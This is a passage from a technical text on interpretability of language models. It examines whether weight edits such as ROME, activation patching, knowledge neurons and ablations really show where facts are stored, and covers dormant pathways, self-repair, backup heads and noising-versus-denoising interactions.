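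and $\lambda$ is the component's *local learning coefficient*. A larger $\lambda$ means that the task constrains the weights in more directions. With two weights and $K = u_1^2 + u_2^2$, both must stay near their trained values, the set is a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, and $\lambda = 1$. If $K = (u_1 + u_2)^2$, any increase in one weight can cancel a decrease in the other. The set is then a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$.

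At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by estimated $\lambda$ agreed moderately well with ranking them by the effect of zeroing their output weights (rank correlation 0.64). The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. This drop suggests that the agreement may not carry over to ordinary language, although Ji and colleagues had identified the components behind the task only on the artificial strings.

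They also followed the components through 154 training checkpoints using a simpler quantity, the Fisher trace, which measures how steeply $K$ rises on average as the weights move away from their trained values. When a component's Fisher trace changed between checkpoints, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But most of this was a trend across the whole model, since pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. A related measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output, tracked the ablation effects almost perfectly (0.97), which is unsurprising because scaling an output down by 5% is already a small ablation.

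A model's sensitivity to changes in a component's weights doesn't show whether the component contains information or only relays it. The model can be very sensitive to changes in a head that only copies a signal from one position to another, because changing the head's weights would spoil the copy. Ji and colleagues also found that most of the change in a component's Fisher trace, a measure of this sensitivity, comes from the rest of the network. They built hybrid models that combined weights from consecutive checkpoints to work out which weights caused each change. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier components for 35% and later ones for 44%. A ranking by $\lambda$ or the Fisher trace can show which weights the model needs, but it is no better than an activation test at showing which weights contain the information.

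### An experiment that could settle the dispute

More comparisons between tracing and editing are unlikely to settle this, because edits succeed in so many layers that success doesn't show where a fact is stored. Researchers need a model in which they know where the information is. They could train one on invented facts, as Iofinova and Alistarh did, but allow each group of facts to update the weights of only one layer. Other researchers, who don't know which layer holds which group, would then trace individual facts. If tracing picks the right layer much more often than guessing the same layer every time would, the inference from activations to weights is sound, at least in that model. If it regularly picks a later layer, it is finding layers that relay information stored earlier. Models trained in this way might store facts in an unusual form, so success would not establish that the inference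 holds in other models.

A second test could use two checkpoints from ordinary pretraining, one from just before the model learns a fact and one from just after. This is the kind of pair that weight patching needs. Researchers could copy components from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, singly and in groups, and trace the same fact in the later one. If the traced layers hold the fact, copying their weights should let the earlier model answer questions about it correctly, including reworded ones. If tracing mostly finds components that only relay the fact, copying the weights of high-scoring components should make no difference, and copying weights from elsewhere in the model should transfer the fact.

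## What a successful edit shows about what was stored

ROME can write an answer into a layer that never held one. In the two-neuron example from the derivation of the edit, the layer turned the Eiffel Tower's key $(3, 1)$ into an output that favoured Paris. Suppose instead that the layer's matrix is all zeros, and that other layers raise the logit of "Paris" by 3. The same formula gives

$$W' = \frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

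The edited layer outputs $(0, 4)$ for the tower, so "Rome" scores 4 and "Paris" scores 3. The edit succeeds even though the layer contained nothing about the tower beforehand.

A layer *encodes* the old answer if the model gets the answer from it in a normal run. A successful edit shows only that the layer can *control* the answer, which it can do without encoding it. A rank-one edit can change one fact and spare the others only if the layer's activations differ between the tower and other subjects, and later layers respond to the vector that the edit adds. Many layers probably meet both conditions, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts in almost every layer they tried.

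### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Activation patching can mislead in the same way when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If $h$ is the activation in the receiving run, $h'$ the activation in the donor run and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

This copies the donor's value along $v$ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show what can go wrong. The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so its output is $x$. The first neuron, which they call *causally disconnected*, varies with the input but has no effect because its output weight is zero. The second, which they call *dormant*, would affect the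 output but never varies. Only the third neuron carries the signal.

Suppose the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

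The last patch works as well as the correct one, although the third neuron still holds 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first neuron differs. Patching moves half of that difference onto the second neuron, which then takes a value it never has in a normal run. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network represents $x$ along this direction.

A search for effective directions tends to find mixtures of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. If $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the disconnected direction and its remaining component is dormant, the effect of the patch is proportional to $\cos\theta\,\sin\theta$, which is zero for either direction alone and greatest for an equal mixture.

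Many of these mixtures are possible in an MLP. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions in which the neuron activations can change without changing the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used the indirect object task to test whether this matters in practice. Layer 8's MLP (counting from zero) lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position to avoid, and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after it, to make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

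| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

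Discarding the part of the direction that the name movers can't read makes little difference in the residual stream, whereas discarding the part that can't affect the output removes most of the effect in the MLP. Patching all the MLP's neurons ought to transfer at least as much information as patching one direction, but it slightly strengthens the original answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about the order of names, so finding an effective direction in the trained MLP doesn't show that it has learned anything about their order.

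### From the patch to a rank-one edit

For one pair of prompts, a rank-one edit can reproduce a patch at the patched token. When the patch is along $v$, the edit $W_2 + ab^\top$ does so if

$$a = (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,W_2 v \qquad\text{and}\qquad b\cdot h = 1$$

Many vectors $b$ satisfy the second condition. Makelov and colleagues choose the one that disturbs other activations least, as ROME does. For patches that changed a fact, such as the location of a landmark, they found negligible differences between the edited and patched models' predictions, even though the edit applies to every token.

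In the small network, changing the output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 2, 1)$ makes the output 5 when the input is 1. The edit is permanent, so an input of 2 now gives 10. It works by connecting the first neuron to the output. That neuron always held a copy of the input, but the old output didn't depend on it.

Converting an edit back into a patch is harder, because $v$ must have length 1 while $a$ and $b$ can be any size. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a looser intervention, which subtracts $(v\cdot h)\,v$ from the activation and lets $v$ have any length. For ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found vectors $v$ that closely reproduced the edits. When they removed the part of $v$ that $W_2$ maps to zero, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 out of 1 in every case. This suggests that the edits detect the subject mostly from neuron activity that did not affect the original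 layer's output.

That would explain how ROME can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact. The residual stream carries information about the subject to neurons in many layers, and a rank-one edit can connect that information to almost any output. These layers are mostly above the one where Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalised best, so the result doesn't show that the usual edits work the same way. An edit is meant to change the model, so relying on a dormant pathway isn't a defect, but it undermines the inference from the edit's success to where the fact was stored.

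### The reply from the developers of the search method

The group that developed the direction search, called distributed alignment search, rejects the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that a faithful direction can also have a large part with no effect on the output. Their example is the third neuron in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Relative to the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, it splits into

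$$(0, 0, 1) = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2) + (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8)$$

where only the first vector on the right affects the output. Patching with that vector alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, just a fifth of the effect. By this test, the correct direction would count as an illusion.

The calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it, as the definition of a patch requires, the hidden activations become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) The misleading direction now passes too, because the part of it that affects the output also points along $(0, 2, 1)$. The network has only one output, so it is too simple to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLPs have 768-dimensional outputs, where the test can distinguish between directions.

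The reply's objections to the experiments are more persuasive. Flipping 4.2% of answers looks like a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 does the task correctly more than 90% of the time and Wu's group had reached about 85% in a study of another model. The share of the logit difference removed can also exaggerate an effect. If the model prefers the right name by only 50.5% to 49.5%, a patch that lowers the first figure to 50.25% removes half the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal. Three components that each removed half the difference would together flip the answer, though none could alone.

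Wu and colleagues also object that the landmark experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. A direction that merely makes the model return the donor's answer would pass this test, so passing it tells us little about how the model recalls landmarks in general. The objection is fair, but ROME also fits its edit to a single fact, so the narrow test is the relevant one for judging what an edit shows.

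When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect object experiment, their learned direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Like Makelov and colleagues, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction that works through a disconnected part is misleading or simply a fact about how the network represents things. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation. The MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, so that patching one would upset the balance. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, every MLP between two communicating components should have an effective direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained such a pair.

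### The best edit at a random place

So far, the effective direction has come from a search at one chosen place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask how the best possible edit at that place compares with the best edit elsewhere. They edit representations (here, the outputs of attention heads), so the problem isn't limited to editing weights.

Wang and Veitch began with an apparently strong localization result. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones. It picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to their outputs as the model answers questions. This makes the model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch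 used judge models to score the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two scores. On this measure, intervening on the chosen heads worked much better than intervening on 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

But the probes and the added vectors come from the same activations. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector, so the method may have been giving the random heads bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit separately for each set of heads, using a preference-learning objective that raises the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. For the selected heads $S$ in one layer, the edit is

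$$r' = r + (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S} W_h b_h$$

where $r$ is the residual stream after the layer, $o$ lists the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. The vectors $a$ and $b_h$ are learned. This is a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix, but it is equivalent to adding a multiple of $b_h$ to the activation of each selected head.

With the trained edits, the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well as an edit that could use every head. The same random sets that had done so poorly before also did about as well in many cases. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective as editing the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

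The formula restricts where a single-head edit writes, but the edit's strength $a\cdot o$ can depend on every head in the layer. The edit may therefore use information that the head doesn't contain. This possibility weakens the evidence that the head *stores* truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch conclude that an edit's success gives little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. But they studied one broad behaviour in one model, and many different edits may raise a truthfulness score by making answers more cautious or conventional. It could be harder to insert a particular fact by editing a random head. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage when the model had to compare fixed answers instead of writing its own, so the probes may have detected something real that the free-text scores missed.

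### Knowledge neurons

A much more specific claim about storage came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They proposed that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express each fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. To find them, they gave each neuron the score

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}(\alpha\bar{a})\,d\alpha$$

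where $\bar a$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation. They kept neurons that scored highly across differently worded prompts for the same fact, and adjusted the thresholds to leave between two and five neurons on average. Pairs of facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs about different relations shared 0.09.

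Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed it by less than 2%. The result of zeroing is not fully independent of how the neurons were chosen. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score used to choose each neuron equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. They therefore selected neurons by approximately the same intervention that they later used to confirm the neurons' role. Their test on new text is better evidence. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

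They then used the neurons to rewrite facts. For each neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word embedding from its output weights and added eight times the new answer's. This made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This control is useful, and many later studies of editing omit it, but a random neuron may hardly be active on the prompt, in which case changing its output weights does little. Editing equally active neurons that scored poorly would have separated a neuron's role in the fact from its activity. The method also writes the new word directly into the weights, so it can succeed even if the neuron never held the old one.

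Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural ones. It found the plural neuron with every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing that neuron also lowered the probability of plural words they hadn't used in the search, such as "both" and "several". By Dai's criteria, grammatical number is as localised as a fact, and its neurons lie in the same top layers as those for facts.

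Other results suggest that these neurons respond to something looser than a grammatical rule. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Although suppression shifted the probabilities, it rarely changed which word BERT preferred. In the most affected set of sentences, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. Edits to fact neurons are also unreliable, and Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

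ROME is far more reliable, so it was given two tests that go beyond paraphrase. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes an answer about "toothache", it should also change the answer about "tooth pain" in the same way. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but did much worse on both of these tests. In one example, the edited model recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. The formula for ROME's side effects predicts this kind of failure, because the edit affects "tooth pain" only to the extent that its key resembles the key for "toothache".

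Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that these methods change how a model continues certain strings of words. Finding a neuron for grammar doesn't rule out neurons that help to recall facts, since a model could store both in similar ways. An edit may also fail the symmetry test because the model learned "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately, in which case changing only one of them matches how the model stores facts. To judge an edit by its consequences, we need to know how well the unedited model handles the consequences of what it learned in training.

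### Whether the consequences follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test what else changes when a fact does. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then makes six kinds of check:

| Test | Expected result after the edit |
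|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
| Composition with a fact about the new answer | Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings |
| Composition with another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
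| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

They tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the other tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results, though these were far from perfect. The models could therefore infer some of these consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so poor reasoning can't account for all the failures.

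More recent work finds the same weakness in questions that chain two facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions that combined the new fact with others. It calls the results "orphaned facts". The depth of the edit seems to be part of the problem. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME edits in later layers can supply the new intermediate answer after the layers that would use it have already run. Replacing the single edit with redundant edits roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of at least 15.5 percentage points, but somewhat reduced specificity and fluency.

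GPT-2 XL is a small, old model that may chain facts badly even without editing. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) compares how three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chain edited and original facts. A model might be fine-tuned to learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked to name the head of state of her country of citizenship without writing out its reasoning. Shi used 213 of these two-step questions, and the answer was never the word the model was trained to produce. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with their original facts.

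To find out why, Shi replaced the activations at the phrase describing the country with the unedited model's activation at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B models fine-tuned in various ways from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step evidently still worked but wasn't getting the right country. In layer 24, near the end of the range where the model reads the country, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

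This is direct evidence that an edit can change the answer without replacing what the model had before. Shi's experiment compares ways of writing a fact rather than places to store it, because the fine-tuning could change every attention and MLP matrix. However, AlphaEdit, which writes to early MLP layers at the subject's name, moved the representation of the country towards the new one without training on that phrase. This modestly supports the view that those layers supply facts to the rest of the model.

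Shi then added a term to the fine-tuning objective that pulls the activation at the phrase towards the activation for the new country. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62% and 71%, well above the models' scores on facts from their original training. Training can therefore build a representation that later layers use more readily than the original, so even an edit with all the right consequences might not have replaced the old fact where the model stored it.

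### Controls for a localization claim

How much a success tells us about storage depends on how often the edit would also succeed in the wrong place. Suppose edits work 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at a layer that doesn't. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that this layer stores the fact by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.96} \approx 1.03$$

which is almost nothing. If edits worked only 10% of the time in the wrong layer, the factor would be 9.9. Researchers should therefore try the same edit at other locations before drawing conclusions from a success, and they must optimise it separately at each one, as Wang and Veitch did. If several locations do equally well, the model may hold several copies of the fact, or none of these locations may hold it. The edits alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

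The direction of the edit needs its own control. Researchers can make a random change of the same size at the same place to test whether any disturbance would have had the effect. For edits to neurons, they should compare against neurons that are equally active on the prompt. Neither control would reveal a dormant pathway, because an edit that opens one has a carefully chosen direction. To test for one, researchers can restrict $b$, the vector that determines when a rank-one edit acts, to the directions that the original $W_2$ passed on. If the edit then fails, it was relying on activity that the original layer discarded, so its earlier success is weak evidence about what the layer contributed.

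Tests of logical consequences should include reversed statements, aliases and two-step questions, scored against the unedited model's performance on comparable facts. A model that fails two-step questions about facts it already knows can't be expected to answer them about an edited fact. The questions should also have answers that never appeared in the editing data. Otherwise a model that has only become more likely to say "Japan" will appear to reason correctly.

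Testing the edited model on unrelated inputs shows whether the edit changed one fact or something broader. These tests usually use neighbouring landmarks, but Niu's result for "scattered" suggests also checking words that merely often occur in similar contexts, as well as ordinary text unrelated to the edit.

An edit could pass all these tests and still have added a new answer that overrides the old one. A more direct test is to remove the layer's contribution for the subject without replacing it. If the model got "Paris" from that layer, it should lose the answer in both direct and two-step questions. Removing the same amount from other layers should leave the answer intact in both kinds of question.

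## Whether ablation measures a component or the network's response to damage

Removing a component shows what it contributed only if the rest of the model behaves as before, which it often doesn't. In the indirect object circuit, three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check for other heads doing the same job, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

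They then repeated path patching in the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the logits, called the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

The ablation measured the combined effect of removing the three name mover heads and the resulting changes in later layers. Someone who saw only the 5% figure would wrongly conclude that these heads hardly matter.

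### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the final normalisation scale held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and recompute everything downstream.

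For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of information they use. Ablating layer 18's attention output, for example, made layer 20's attention output add much more to the logit of the top answer. Late MLPs normally lower that logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was roughly proportional to the loss, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

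Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model also compensates for ablation and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define

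$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Across a million tokens of the Pile, many late heads in Pythia-1B and heads in several other models showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated for some of the effect lost when a head was ablated. The amount varied greatly, even for the same head. Later components might compensate for hardly any of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction.

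Part of the effect needs no other component to change. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

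Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, a drop more than a third smaller than the expected 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a typical head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

They also found neurons that oppose a head's output in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most differed from prompt to prompt.

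"Self-repair" therefore describes a result that can have several causes. Some of these, such as a neuron that stops subtracting or a change of scale, are not backups in the usual sense.

### Why editing the weights doesn't avoid the problem

Zeroing a head's output matrix has the same effect as zeroing its activation at every position, so backup heads, opposing neurons and normalisation respond to both in the same way. Although the weight edit is permanent, the later layers still compute from the damaged state on every run.

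A plain weight ablation may make the problem worse, since it amounts to zero ablation. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on every token where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with its value on unrelated text reduced the scale on 91% of those tokens. Mean ablation reduced it on 99%, so turning the weight edit into a mean ablation would hardly help.

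With activation interventions, a researcher can ablate a head while holding every later component at its original value for that prompt, which isolates the head's direct effect. A fixed weight edit can't do this, because those values differ from prompt to prompt. The total effect is the right measure of what a lasting edit will do to the model, but it is a poor guide to what the head was doing before the edit.

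### Noising, denoising and the interaction between them

The response of the rest of the network also explains why noising and denoising can disagree so much about the same head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the disagreement as a single quantity. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a researcher patches one component in each direction:

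| | Rest of the model clean | Rest of the model corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | 4 | 3 |
| Component corrupted | 3.5 | 0 |

Denoising raises the output from 0 to 3, so its effect is 3. Noising lowers it from 4 to 3.5, so its effect is 0.5. The *interaction* is the difference between them, which also equals

$$4 - 3 - 3.5 + 0 = -2.5$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*, so that

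$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{3}_{\text{pure indirect effect}} + \underbrace{(-2.5)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is zero when the component makes the same difference whatever state the rest of the model is in. Denoising measures what the component does when the rest of the model is computing from the wrong prompt. The word "pure" comes from causal inference and doesn't mean that this is the component's real contribution.

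The invented numbers are close to a real case. For one name mover in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9), the pure effect was 2.575 and the interaction was −2.281, so the noising effect was 0.294. Of the 144 heads, this one ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

A negative interaction can have different causes. Suppose the component supplies 3 and the rest of the model supplies 3.5, but a later step caps the total at 4. This gives the four outputs in the table, although no part of the model compensates for the loss of another. Now suppose there is no cap, and the rest of the model supplies 1 when the component works and 3.5 when it fails. The four outputs are the same, but now the rest of the model acts as a backup. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record what the other components contribute in each run as well as the final output.

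The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. To be exact,

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is how far the rest of the stream moves, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. If the two prompts are very similar, the first two factors are small. If the later computation is linear, the curvature is zero.

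When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted indirect object prompts by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.919). When they used three unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small. It was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, where a researcher using noising would largely disagree with one using denoising about which heads matter.

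With three unrelated names, neither ranking recovers the circuit. Noising moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, because their signal has nothing to act on in a prompt where no name repeats. Swapping the names would make the rankings agree more closely, but both would then miss some of those detecting heads. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they have found the whole circuit.

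Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less harm on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. They help while it is, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit is ablated, they favour the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

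In the same measurements, only some of the backup heads changed much when the name movers were removed. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect either way, with changes of at most 0.02, so they seem to have been doing the job already. Another backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

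A head that does nothing until another fails looks irrelevant in any test on the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore test each head twice. They ablate it in the intact model, then ablate it again after removing a chosen set $S$ of main heads. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

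The effect size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the changes in the logits across possible next tokens, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities and averaged over prompts. Researchers can compute it without naming a right and a wrong answer. A head's score is the change in its effect size between the two measurements, so a head that goes from 0.1 to 1.2 scores 1.1, while one that stays at 2 scores zero, however important it is.

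Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by comparing their effects before and after the removal. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when effects were measured only after the removal and 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The signal was specific to the name movers. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

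The high score is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by removing the same three name movers and looking for large direct effects. The method mostly recovers their list, without anyone having to specify which two names to compare.

A freezing test gives better evidence that the backup heads compensate for the missing name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then froze the backup heads at the values they had before the removal, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their method ranked highest instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

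Normalisation can't explain this case. With the normalisation scale frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved.

The results are weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed in direction with a separate freezing measurement in eleven of twelve tests on other groups of heads, but the average rank correlation across the twelve tests was only 0.12. A researcher must also specify the main heads first, so the method can only extend an existing explanation.

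### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation is a response that was there all along, and that it looks like a reaction to ablation because each ablation tests only one strength of intervention. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that is inactive until it is needed.

They put every replacement value on a single scale. Take a prompt and a matched partner with the opposite answer. If $a$ is a neuron's activation on the prompt and $m$ is the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

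$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. The earlier example of a neuron whose activation is 11 for Italian landmarks and 9 for French ones shows how the usual ablations fall on this scale:

| New activation | Dose on the Italian prompt | Dose on the French prompt |
|---|---|---|
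| 11 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −10 | 10 |

Setting the neuron to zero on the French prompt makes the signal for France ten times as strong instead of removing it. Mean ablation is safer, but only if the average lies at the midpoint. If most of the reference prompts were about Italy, the average might be 10.8. That is a dose of 0.8 on the Italian prompt, which hardly changes anything, and −0.8 on the French one, which is almost a full swap. In both kinds of ablation, the dose depends on the data and varies from one pair of prompts to the next.

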